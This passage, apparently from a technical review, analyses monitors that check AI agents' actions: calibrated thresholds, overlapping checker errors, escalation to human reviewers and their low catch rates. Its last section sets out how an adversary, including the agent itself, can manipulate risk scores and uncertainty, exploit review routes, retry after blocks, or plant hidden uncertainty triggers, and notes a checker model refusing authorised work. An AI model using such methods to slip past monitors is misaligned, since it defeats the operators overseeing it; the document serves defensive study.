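Pona and colleagues set the threshold with Learn-then-Test, described in the previous section. The operator can cap the share of cases sent to the expert or require a minimum accuracy. In one experiment with the strong expert, they required at least 80% accuracy and allowed at most a 10% chance of choosing a threshold that missed this target. They split the data at random 500 times and compared Learn-then-Test with simply choosing a threshold that met the target on the calibration data.

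| | Statistically tested threshold | Untested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that missed the accuracy target | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Trials that returned a usable threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share of cases sent to the expert | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The last two rows cover only trials that returned a threshold. A trial that returns no threshold can't miss the target, so the first row looks somewhat better than it should. Among the trials that returned a threshold, 8.5% missed the target. In the 34% of trials that returned none, an operator would have to collect more labels, accept a lower target or fall back on a default such as sending every case to the expert.

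These results provide little evidence about rare harmful actions. Half the cases in the datasets were high-stakes, and an accuracy target is easy to meet when harm is rare, as is a limit on selective risk. About two-thirds of the test cases were conversations or medical notes, and only the tool-use dataset resembled an action monitor's work. A case could also be high-stakes without anyone doing anything wrong.

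Delegation value also measures changes in probability, while an operator's losses depend on decisions. In the running example, if the system must either allow or block an action after the second check, it blocks actions that score above 0.048. Suppose the first checker scores a harmful action at 0.60 and the second scores it at 0.95. The delegation value is 0.35, but the system would block the action either way. If another harmful action scores 0.03 and then 0.10, the delegation value is only 0.07, but the second check leads the system to block an action it would have allowed, which avoids a loss of 100. If a safe action's score falls from 0.10 to 0.03, the delegation value is again 0.07, but the system now allows an action it would have blocked, which avoids a loss of 5.

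An action monitor should therefore predict how much the second check would reduce the loss, rather than how much it would change the probability, and subtract the cost of the check. Training such a predictor would require examples of harmful actions that the first checker allowed and the second caught. These are scarce, and a system that sends only flagged or uncertain actions to the second checker will never collect them.

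### When both checkers make the same mistakes

The effect of shared errors depends on how the system combines the checkers' verdicts. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of harmful actions and raise false alarms on 5% of safe ones. A system could block an action only if both flag it, as auto mode does, or block it if either does.

| Overlap between errors | Both must flag: misses | Both must flag: false alarms | Either can flag: misses | Either can flag: false alarms |
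|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 36% | 0.25% | 4% | 9.75% |
| Half of each checker's errors shared | 30% | 2.5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| All errors shared | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |

When both checkers must flag an action to block it, the second checker is useful because it clears the first one's false alarms, so it helps less when the two share false alarms. Shared misses reduce the total miss rate in this setup, because the second checker overturns fewer correct flags. When either checker can block an action alone, shared misses become the problem. The second checker must then also examine actions that the first one would allow, which makes it much more expensive to run.

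The checkers' individual error rates don't show how much their errors overlap. In the Gemini study, a model disguised requests for help with attacks by rewriting them. The selected probe missed 42% of these requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. If the errors were independent, both would miss the same request about 9% of the time, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 21%. An operator has to run both checkers on the same harmful cases to find it, including cases the first checker scores as safe.

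Averaging the two scores works best when their errors differ, an assumption McKenzie and colleagues state explicitly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks, also uses a probe to decide which exchanges reach a second classifier, then averages the logits of the two. Averaging limits the damage from a bad expert, but it also weakens a good expert's corrections. In the wrist-scan example, the average score is about 0.53, barely on the wrong side of 0.5. In the car example, it is about 0.5, so the result is undecided even though the expert is correct and nearly certain.

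The likelihood-ratio method described above can account for overlap because it estimates how the two scores vary together. If the second score nearly always repeats the first, it hardly changes the ratio. A reliable estimate requires many harmful examples.

### What a second checker can add with the same information

More reasoning about the same input can clear false alarms, as it does in auto mode, but it can't supply a fact or rule missing from the input.

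Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The agent proposes to delete some that belong to a colleague. If 40% of users who make such a request would object, the best possible estimate of the risk from the request alone is 0.4, and a stronger model can't improve on it. Blocking has an expected loss of 3, while asking the user has a loss of 2 and reveals whether they object.

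Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of case in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* by running the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had built these tasks for *Measuring the Permission Gate*, to stress-test auto mode. Each task has a reference answer that lists what the agent may change, but the user's request often omits some of these limits.

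| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the products blocked out-of-scope actions at a significantly different rate from authorised ones. Codex's checker blocked 7% of out-of-scope actions and 10% of authorised ones. It had the most information, since it could read tool outputs and run read-only queries. The products can't be ranked from these figures because each one judged its own agent's actions.

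The researchers then resubmitted the recorded actions without running them, changing one condition at a time. They first replaced each checker with a stronger model from the same company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's checker also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions from other tasks, up from 23. Judged by the miss rate alone, these refusals would have looked like better judgement.

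More context alone didn't reduce misses overall. When nine models took the same test, the overall miss rate was 58% with the user's request and the agent's tool calls, and 59% after the researchers added tool outputs and facts such as each file's owner. False alarms fell from 25% to 16%. The effect on misses varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

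This is because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. The fact that a file belongs to a colleague, for example, doesn't show whether the user wanted to keep colleagues' files. Yang and colleagues therefore added one sentence to each request stating its limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete. In the common test, misses fell from 58% to 9% and false alarms from 25% to 9%. With the limits stated, the extra context became useful. Tool outputs reduced misses to 2%, and current facts about each target reduced them to 1%.

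These sentences contained the rules the researchers used to label the actions, so the results show what a checker can do when the user's limits are complete and clear. Real users may not think of every limit in advance, and some might not mind actions that the benchmark counts as out of scope.

Added context reduced misses in a test where the missing information was mostly about the environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes synthetic attacks that Apollo Research inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic gave the classifier more information, including whether a code repository was public, and added rules about which data could go where. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those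 it had previously caught. Anthropic changed both the information and the rules, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

Settling the user's limits before the agent starts may prevent out-of-scope actions. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks with the limits stated in the request, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs.

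## Passing uncertain cases to people

A stronger model can't look up a limit that the user never stated, such as whose files an agent may delete, so the system has to pass the case to a person. This works only if the monitor detects such cases and the person decides them well.

### A monitor that can ask

Chen and colleagues trained Safety Sentry, the monitor described earlier, to answer EXECUTE, ASK or REFUSE. To collect examples, they ran agents on nine real business applications filled with invented data, including a password manager and a ticketing system. They kept one, an email server, for a separate test, and added cases from five public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each step independently, and the researchers settled the disagreements. This gave 9,203 labelled steps, 7,767 for training and 1,436 for testing.

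The labelling rules reserve REFUSE for actions that are unacceptable whatever the user says, such as stealing credentials or destroying audit records. EXECUTE covers reading data and making small, contained changes. A step gets the ASK label for one of five reasons:

- A critical detail is missing, such as the amount of a payment.
- It is unclear whether the requester has the authority.
- The action is irreversible and has a large impact.
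- The target matches several objects, such as two files with the same name.
- The agent has assumed something about the current state without checking it.

Safety Sentry gives the three verdicts probabilities *p*_E, *p*_A and *p*_R. Unless REFUSE is the most likely, it calculates

*q* = *p*_E / (*p*_E + *p*_A)

and executes the action if *q* is at or above a threshold τ. If *q* is lower, it asks.

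For example, suppose the probabilities are 0.50 for EXECUTE, 0.30 for ASK and 0.20 for REFUSE. REFUSE isn't the largest, so the monitor calculates *q* = 0.50/0.80 = 0.625. It chooses ASK if τ is 0.68 and EXECUTE if τ is 0.6.

Two error rates describe the boundary between executing and asking. The over-ask rate is the share of EXECUTE cases in which the monitor asks, and the under-ask rate is the share of ASK cases that it executes. The table shows results at τ = 0.68, and its last column gives the share of REFUSE cases that each model refused.

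| Model | Accuracy | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate | REFUSE cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry (4 billion parameters) | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Same model before training | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.9% | 6.7% | 80.1% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |

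Safety Sentry had an advantage because it was the only model trained on labels made with these rules, while the others received only a short summary of the rules. On the email server, which was new to all the models, its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank to 4.6 percentage points (85.4% against 80.8%), and its over-ask rate rose to 16.5%. Chen and colleagues chose τ = 0.68 on the test set itself, but τ = 0.65, chosen on separate data, gave almost the same results.

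Training helped most when the right verdict depended on the user. In pairs of cases where adding a user profile changed the correct label, Safety Sentry was 88.4% accurate without the profile and 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%.

About a third of the test cases called for a question, a far larger share than an ordinary session would contain. If 980 of 1,000 actions were routine and 20 called for a question, the same error rates would produce about 49 needless questions and at most 19 useful ones.

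### Asking is different from being unsure

An ASK label means that the request leaves a question open, and a monitor can assign that label with high confidence. In one test case, a user had heard that a customer would wire $18,000 that day and told the agent to record the payment in advance. Safety Sentry gave ASK a probability of 0.964, so its uncertainty about the label was low even though the request left open whether the payment existed.

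The monitor can also be wrong with high confidence. In another case, a colleague said that the company's data protection officer had approved making someone an administrator. The correct label was ASK, because nobody had confirmed the approval. Safety Sentry gave EXECUTE 0.892 and ASK 0.073, so *q* was 0.92, and only a threshold above that would have produced a question.

The rule also works badly when the monitor's probability is split between EXECUTE and REFUSE. Suppose an encoded script could be harmless or malicious, and the monitor gives EXECUTE 0.48, ASK 0.05 and REFUSE 0.47. REFUSE doesn't have the highest probability, and *q* is 0.48/0.53 = 0.91, so the script runs. To send such cases to a person, an operator needs another condition, such as escalating every action for which *p*_R is above a few per cent.

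### Other third labels

Other monitors use a third label for different purposes. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label marks content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on an application's policy, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The developers trained strict and lenient versions of the model and applied the label to examples on which the versions disagreed. The borderline text found this way may include text the models misread as well as text that people dispute.

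The operator can handle "controversial" cases without human review by choosing a strict mode, which treats them all as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats them all as safe. For judging requests, the largest version's F1 score was 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode on one benchmark, but 68.8% and 81.3% on another. Neither mode is better on every benchmark because the benchmarks follow different policies.

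Some guards send the problem back to the agent. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the guard chooses between PROCEED, UPDATE and REFUSE. UPDATE is for a legitimate task that has picked up a harmful instruction, for example from a web page. The guard explains the problem, the agent revises its plan, and the guard checks it again. Compared with using no guard, this reduced the average success rate of attacks across the tests from 74.5% to 10.4% and raised completion of the legitimate tasks from 28.5% to 68.6%.

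Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, use corrective feedback for ordinary mistakes, such as a missing argument in a tool call. A person receives an alert, with the full history, only if the agent uses up its retries. Their guardrails fixed 19.9% of failures and had a false positive rate of 0.5%. This feedback reduces the number of cases sent to reviewers when the agent can find the answer itself, but it doesn't help if only the user knows the answer.

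The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) has the label closest to "I can't tell". It tracks which data went into each file and returns "unknown" if that record is incomplete. Out of 120 forbidden actions, it flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. Out of 120 harmless ones, it flagged 5 and returned "unknown" for 2. When records had gaps and every "unknown" was blocked, agents completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a reviewer and stating what evidence is missing.

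### How often people stop dangerous actions

Anthropic tested how people respond to permission prompts before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it caused no harm, and the vendor recorded each tester's choice.

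Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures.

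| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Sending the testers every command that auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells the product and commissioned the study. The testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own files were at risk in the test environment. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others in ways that explain part of the decline. Most importantly, the study measured how people respond to one bad prompt among many routine ones, not how a security reviewer responds to a flagged action that comes with an explanation.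 Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands.

Data from real use suggests the same habit. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because careful users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every action were safe. Users may also reject plans they consider safe because they prefer another approach. But many users have stopped reviewing altogether, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

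Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who knew of none.

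People did better in two smaller experiments. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each, half of them forbidden. Volunteers blocked 45% of the forbidden actions with a basic approval prompt and 76% with the best of four displays. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven that went beyond the assigned task. These rates can't be compared directly, because the actions differed and bad ones were far more common than in real use.

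### The review band with imperfect reviewers

The cost example used earlier assumed that reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they catch a share *d* of harmful actions and never block a safe one. A review then has an expected loss of

2 + 100*p*(1 − *d*),

because the harmful actions they miss still run. Allowing has a loss of 100*p* and blocking has a loss of 5(1 − *p*), as before. Review is the best choice when *p* is between

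0.02/*d* and 3/(105 − 100*d*).

If reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions, the upper end of the range where review is the best choice falls from 0.6 to 0.2, while the lower end rises only from 0.02 to 0.022. At *p* = 0.5, blocking has a loss of 2.5 and review has a loss of 7. The system should therefore block the actions that look most alarming without asking, and send reviewers those with a fairly low but uncertain risk.

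The band disappears when *d* is below 0.42. At the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, the lower formula gives 0.147, which is above the 0.033 from the upper formula, so no action is worth reviewing. The best rule is to allow actions below 0.048 and block the rest.

Real reviewers also block safe actions. Volunteers using Hossain and colleagues' best display blocked 14% of harmless actions, and Yan's participants blocked 6% of the actions their task required. The last column below includes these errors.

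| Reviewers | Harmful actions caught | Band if no safe actions are blocked | Band with observed false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.02–0.6 | – |
| Assumed | 90% | 0.022–0.2 | – |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 76% | 0.026–0.10 | 0.035–0.080 |
| Yan, approving every action | 60% | 0.034–0.066 | 0.038–0.060 |
| Hossain and colleagues, basic prompt | 45% | 0.044–0.050 | None |
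| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | None | None |

The result depends on the loss assigned to each review, which would be lower for a quick click than for a careful reading. Even reviewers who catch 13.6% of harmful actions would be worth using for some cases if that loss were below about 0.65. The calculation also treats *d* as fixed, although it might rise if reviewers saw fewer prompts and more of them mattered.

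### Whether fewer, harder cases restore attention

Yan's experiment comes closest to testing whether people are more careful when a model filters the prompts first. In one group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to the participant. Those 10 included all seven actions that went beyond the task, which raised their share of the prompts from 39% to 70%. Participants in this group blocked 53.9% of these seven actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that reviewed all 18. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that filtering made people more careful.

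A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they put off most decisions. They blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that was asked to approve every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in the third group, 133 ran because the participant had approved them.

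The experiment took about 11 minutes, so participants may never have become tired enough for fewer prompts to help. Some of the unrequested actions were mild. For example, most people who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm a flight did so, perhaps because they wanted the call.

Turan simulated what happens if reviewers do tire. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reviewing all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while reviewing 64% of the actions let 42% through. This difference follows from the assumed decline, which Turan didn't measure in people. Real reviewers may follow a different pattern, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

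The evidence is better for sending people the cases on which the model is unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences for factual errors. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the people's answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

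People did worse on these 280 sentences than on the full set, but they still helped because the AI's accuracy fell further. Anthropic's testers offered no such advantage, because auto mode also caught almost everything they caught. An operator should therefore measure reviewers on the cases that would reach them. Participants in Jain and colleagues' study rated the whole set, so the study shows the benefit of choosing the right cases but not whether a shorter queue improves attention.

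AI companies already have reviewers who see only the records of agents' work that a monitor has flagged. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors with artificial attacks. It recommends that companies report how often reviewers escalate the attacks that reach them. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how well reviewers judge flagged records.

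### Capacity and delay

Review time depends on how much the reviewer has to read. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16 seconds with the basic prompt and 33 seconds with the best display. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), people needed 8 to 12 minutes to evaluate a complete run by an agent doing industrial work.

The escalating monitor described earlier sent 1,850 of 100,000 actions to review. At 33 seconds each, that is about 17 hours of work. If reviewers had to spend 10 minutes reading a full run for each case, the reviews would take about 308 hours.

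Delays grow faster than workload. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and review times vary, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of cases a reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour. A reviewer who needs 10 minutes per case can handle six an hour. If three arrive each hour, a decision comes 20 minutes after arrival on average, and if five arrive, it comes after an hour. When reviewers are busy, a small drop in escalations can therefore make delays much shorter.

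In the reviews that GovAI describes, the agent has already acted, so a delay gives harm more time to spread but doesn't hold up any work. GovAI recommends that companies also report the time between an attack and its detection. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning responsibility in AI applications, says escalation procedures should name the responsible people and set response times. It warns that overloaded reviewers tend to sign off without examining the evidence.

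### What the reviewer sees

Many approval prompts show a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Of the 290 problem reports the paper covers, 31 involved prompts that gave too little information to judge, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

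Hossain and colleagues measured how much reviewers benefit from better information. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so the reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file with the earlier step and the user's limit.

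| What the reviewer sees | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Tool call, user's limits and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, linked and summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The last two displays contained the same facts, and the adjusted difference between them was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The summary gave no benefit when a violation depended on several linked steps. Each display had only 20 users. They expected many bad requests, so a reviewer who sees one a week might gain less.

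A monitor could also show the reviewer its verdict. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises that an escalation message state what is at stake, ask a question that the reviewer can answer in one line, list the options, recommend one and explain why the system can't decide. The experiments by Jain and colleagues give a reason to leave out the recommendation. When people saw the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation, they relied too much on the AI. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. This benefit disappeared as people gained practice.

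Overreliance is a particular problem in uncertain cases because the monitor's verdict is more likely to be wrong. Showing the reviewer which part of the encoded script the monitor couldn't decode would be safer than showing "probably safe, 55%".

### Whom to ask

Users can clarify what they meant, and a policy's owner can fill a gap in the rules. Few users can read an encoded script, so it should go to a security reviewer if a stronger model and an isolated test run haven't resolved the uncertainty.

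Someone other than the user may have the authority to approve an agent's action. If a colleague reports that the data protection officer approved an administrator role, the user can only repeat that second-hand claim, so the monitor's question should go to the officer. Safety Sentry writes a question with each ASK verdict, but it has only one ASK label, so something else must choose the recipient.

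The effect of a user's approval also depends on the action. If an assistant proposes an unrequested $12 travel insurance policy and the user says yes, the purchase is authorised, even though Yan's experiment counts it as going beyond the task. But approval doesn't make a malicious script safe or give the user the right to give away customers' data, so the user can be wrong to approve those actions.

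In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. They recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach, because otherwise an agent may try the same thing another way. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve because they are tired of the prompts.

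That warning matters if an operator uses reviewers' decisions as labels for calibrating the monitor. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reviewed actions are harmful and reviewers catch 13.6% of them. Reviewers would then label about 27 actions as harmful, and the monitor would be calibrated to a risk of 2.7% when the true risk is 20%. To correct for this, the operator could plant known dangerous actions among the reviews, measure how many reviewers catch, and have specialists recheck a random sample of approvals.

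## How an adversary can exploit risk scores and uncertainty signals

Most of the error rates given so far come from tests where nobody tried to mislead the monitor. An adversary can search for inputs that produce a particular error, so a signal that is reliable on ordinary actions may fail on an attack.

The agent itself may be the adversary, since it writes the commands that the monitor judges and often explains them too. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, it follows instructions planted in something it read, or it pursues a goal of its own. The company says it doesn't currently see the last of these in practice. Planted instructions come from a third party, such as the writer of a web page or email that the agent reads. If the monitor reads the same text, the third party can influence it too. Someone who trains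 the monitor can also build in a weakness before anyone uses it.

### Four directions of manipulation

An adversary can try to push the risk score or the uncertainty up or down.

| Change | What the adversary gains |
|---|---|
| Lower risk | A harmful action runs. |
| Higher risk | The monitor blocks safe work, or harmless actions fill the review queue. |
| Lower uncertainty | A harmful action that the monitor wrongly scores as safe avoids a review. |
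| Higher uncertainty | Harmless actions fill the review queue. Under some rules, a blocked action goes to a reviewer who may approve it. |

Lower uncertainty helps the adversary only if the risk score is also low. Suppose an attempt to lower the risk score succeeds 30% of the time, and so does an attempt to keep uncertainty low. If the two are independent, both succeed 9% of the time. If the same misleading text always achieves both or neither, both succeed 30% of the time, and the uncertainty signal adds no protection.

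### When uncertainty can turn a block into a review

Suppose a monitor blocks actions with a risk score above 0.6 and sends the rest to review only when its uncertainty is high. An adversary who wants a harmful action to run unchecked must keep both the score and the uncertainty low. Raising the monitor's uncertainty about a blocked action would not unblock it.

If high uncertainty can also turn a block into a review, an adversary no longer has to make a dangerous action look safe. Making the monitor unsure is enough to put the action in front of a reviewer. The ransomware policy described earlier allows this, because it automatically contains a suspicious program only when uncertainty is low. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions, a harmful action sent to review has a 10% chance of running. The chance is 24% if reviewers catch 76%, as volunteers did using Hossain and colleagues' best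 display, and 86% if they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did.

Some high scores are unreliable, which gives operators a reason to let uncertainty overturn blocks. In the earlier example, only 30% of the unfamiliar actions that a monitor scored 0.9 were harmful. Blocking these actions has an average loss of 3.5, compared with 2 for a perfect review. But if reviewers catch a share *d* of harmful actions, the loss from a review is 2 + 30(1 − *d*), which is below 3.5 only when *d* is above 95%. With weaker reviewers, the operator should keep the block even without an adversary.

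Review is easier to justify when a false alarm does more damage. If wrongly containing a program causes a loss of 50, blocking these actions causes an average loss of 35, compared with 9.2 for sending them to reviewers who catch 76% of the harmful ones. But an adversary who learns to use the review route will raise the share of harmful actions in it. Blocking becomes better again once that share passes about 65%, so the operator needs to keep measuring it.

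A single risk score has a milder form of the same weakness. If the review band ends at 0.6, an adversary who lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.5 turns a block into a review. This is harder when the band is set for realistic reviewers. If reviewers are as accurate as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were with the best display, the band ends at 0.08, so the adversary would have to lower the score below 0.08 to avoid a block.

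An agent can also reach a human approver by being blocked repeatedly. According to Anthropic, Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so an agent that keeps proposing dangerous actions will eventually get to ask the user. The user may be more careful than Anthropic's testers were, since a series of blocks is a warning. When Claude Code runs without a user to ask, it ends the process instead, so the agent can't seek approval this way.

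The limits are still useful because each attempt is another chance for the monitor to make a mistake. Auto mode missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data. If each attempt independently had a 5.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 16% over three attempts and 69% over 20. Attempts by one agent are probably similar to one another, so the real chance would grow more slowly.

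### Confidence under attack

The most recent evidence concerns fast decision models, which return a choice and a probability without writing out their reasoning. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in November 2026: two versions of Jev, GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1. Each model had to choose the right button on 1,440 simulated web pages. The researchers then added to each page a third-party comment that gave either a false answer or a false reading of the evidence.

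On the unmodified pages, the models were right 91.0% of the time on average, and their expected calibration error was 2.6%. For 81.2% of the tasks, at least one of the two comments led the model to the wrong button the researchers chose in advance. Calibration error rose to about 36% with either kind of comment.

A confidence threshold didn't solve the problem. In six of the eight combinations of model and comment type, most of the wrong choices on tasks the model had previously got right had a confidence of 0.8 or more. Raising the threshold sometimes increased the error rate among the remaining choices. Good calibration on ordinary pages therefore didn't show whether the confidence would stay reliable on pages with misleading text.

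Brief reasoning helped much more. On 48 of the tasks, GPT-6 Luna Decisions was right on 38.5% of the misleading pages. GPT-6 Luna, which has the same underlying model but writes a short chain of reasoning first, was right on 95.8%. It used fewer than 30 reasoning tokens on average, but the mean response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. A router that sent only low-confidence choices to the slower model would miss many of the errors. It would be safer to send the slower model every choice that depends on text from an untrusted source.

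Telling the fast models to treat outside claims with caution made false answers less effective, but made false readings of the evidence more effective for three of the four models. Newer models don't necessarily resist both kinds of false claim. On tasks that compared two numbers, false answers misled Jev 1.13 in 55.0% of cases and Jev 1.14 in 6.2%, while false readings of the evidence misled both versions more than 80% of the time.

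*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) studied the confidence that models state in words or numbers. It mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, all now more than two years old. Prompt changes designed to lower confidence reduced its average by up to about 30 percentage points. In the main tests, confidence typically fell by about 20 points when an attack worked, but many attacks had no effect on it. Changes that weren't aimed at confidence lowered it by at most 5%.

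Defences were largely ineffective. Rephrasing the input or altering it at random also changed the stated confidence on many harmless prompts, and filters let most of the manipulated prompts through. Obadinma and Zhu tried only to lower confidence. They expect less room to raise it, because the models already stated high confidence on most questions. The study is therefore better evidence about turning a monitor's blocks into reviews and filling the review queue than about making a monitor confidently label a harmful action "safe".

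An adversary can also raise or lower a model's confidence without changing its answer. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, using four models of 2 to 12 billion parameters that answer questions about images. They made small changes to the images and kept only the changes that left the model's answer identical. One system accepted an answer only if a probe on the model's activations gave it a confidence above a threshold, set so that 10% of wrong answers on the original images were accepted. Under attack, the system accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected.

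The attacker in that study had full access to the model. In the most damaging version, the attacker also knew which answers were right, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to an ordinary attack. Training the probe to resist the attack made it less informative. Reading confidence from a separate model helped, but the protection weakened as the attacker gained access to that model. An operator who uses an openly available guard model should therefore assume that adversaries can study it.

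Someone who trains a model can build in a way to manipulate its uncertainty. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, trained four open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters to become less certain whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the input. With the simplest trigger, uncertainty rose in 97–100% of cases while the models kept the same top answer. The label sets from conformal prediction also grew. The researchers counted any increase as a success, so these rates don't show how large the increases were.

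They tried three defences on one of the models. More training on clean data left the attack's success rate at 100%, a filter for suspicious words reduced it to 98%, and removing a fifth of the model's parameters reduced it to 76.8%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tests used multiple-choice questions. A monitor with such a trigger could pass every ordinary test of accuracy and calibration. Conformal thresholds wouldn't help, because calibration examples without the trigger don't resemble the attack.

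None of the four studies tested an action monitor, so they can't show how often an adversary could change such a monitor's uncertainty. But they show that an uncertainty signal can fail along with the verdict it is supposed to check.

### An operator who abuses abstention

A company can also misuse the uncertainty of a model it runs. A lender that wants to avoid a group of applicants could have its model report low confidence for them and send them through a slow review instead of rejecting them openly. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) demonstrated this on loan data by lowering the model's confidence for people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. The training pushed confidence towards 60% for this group, although the model was right about 94% of the time. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 91.7% to 91.8%, so an audit of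 accuracy would have missed the manipulation.

A platform that runs agents could do the same to actions that use a competitor's service. Every such action would go to review, and the platform could present the delay as caution.

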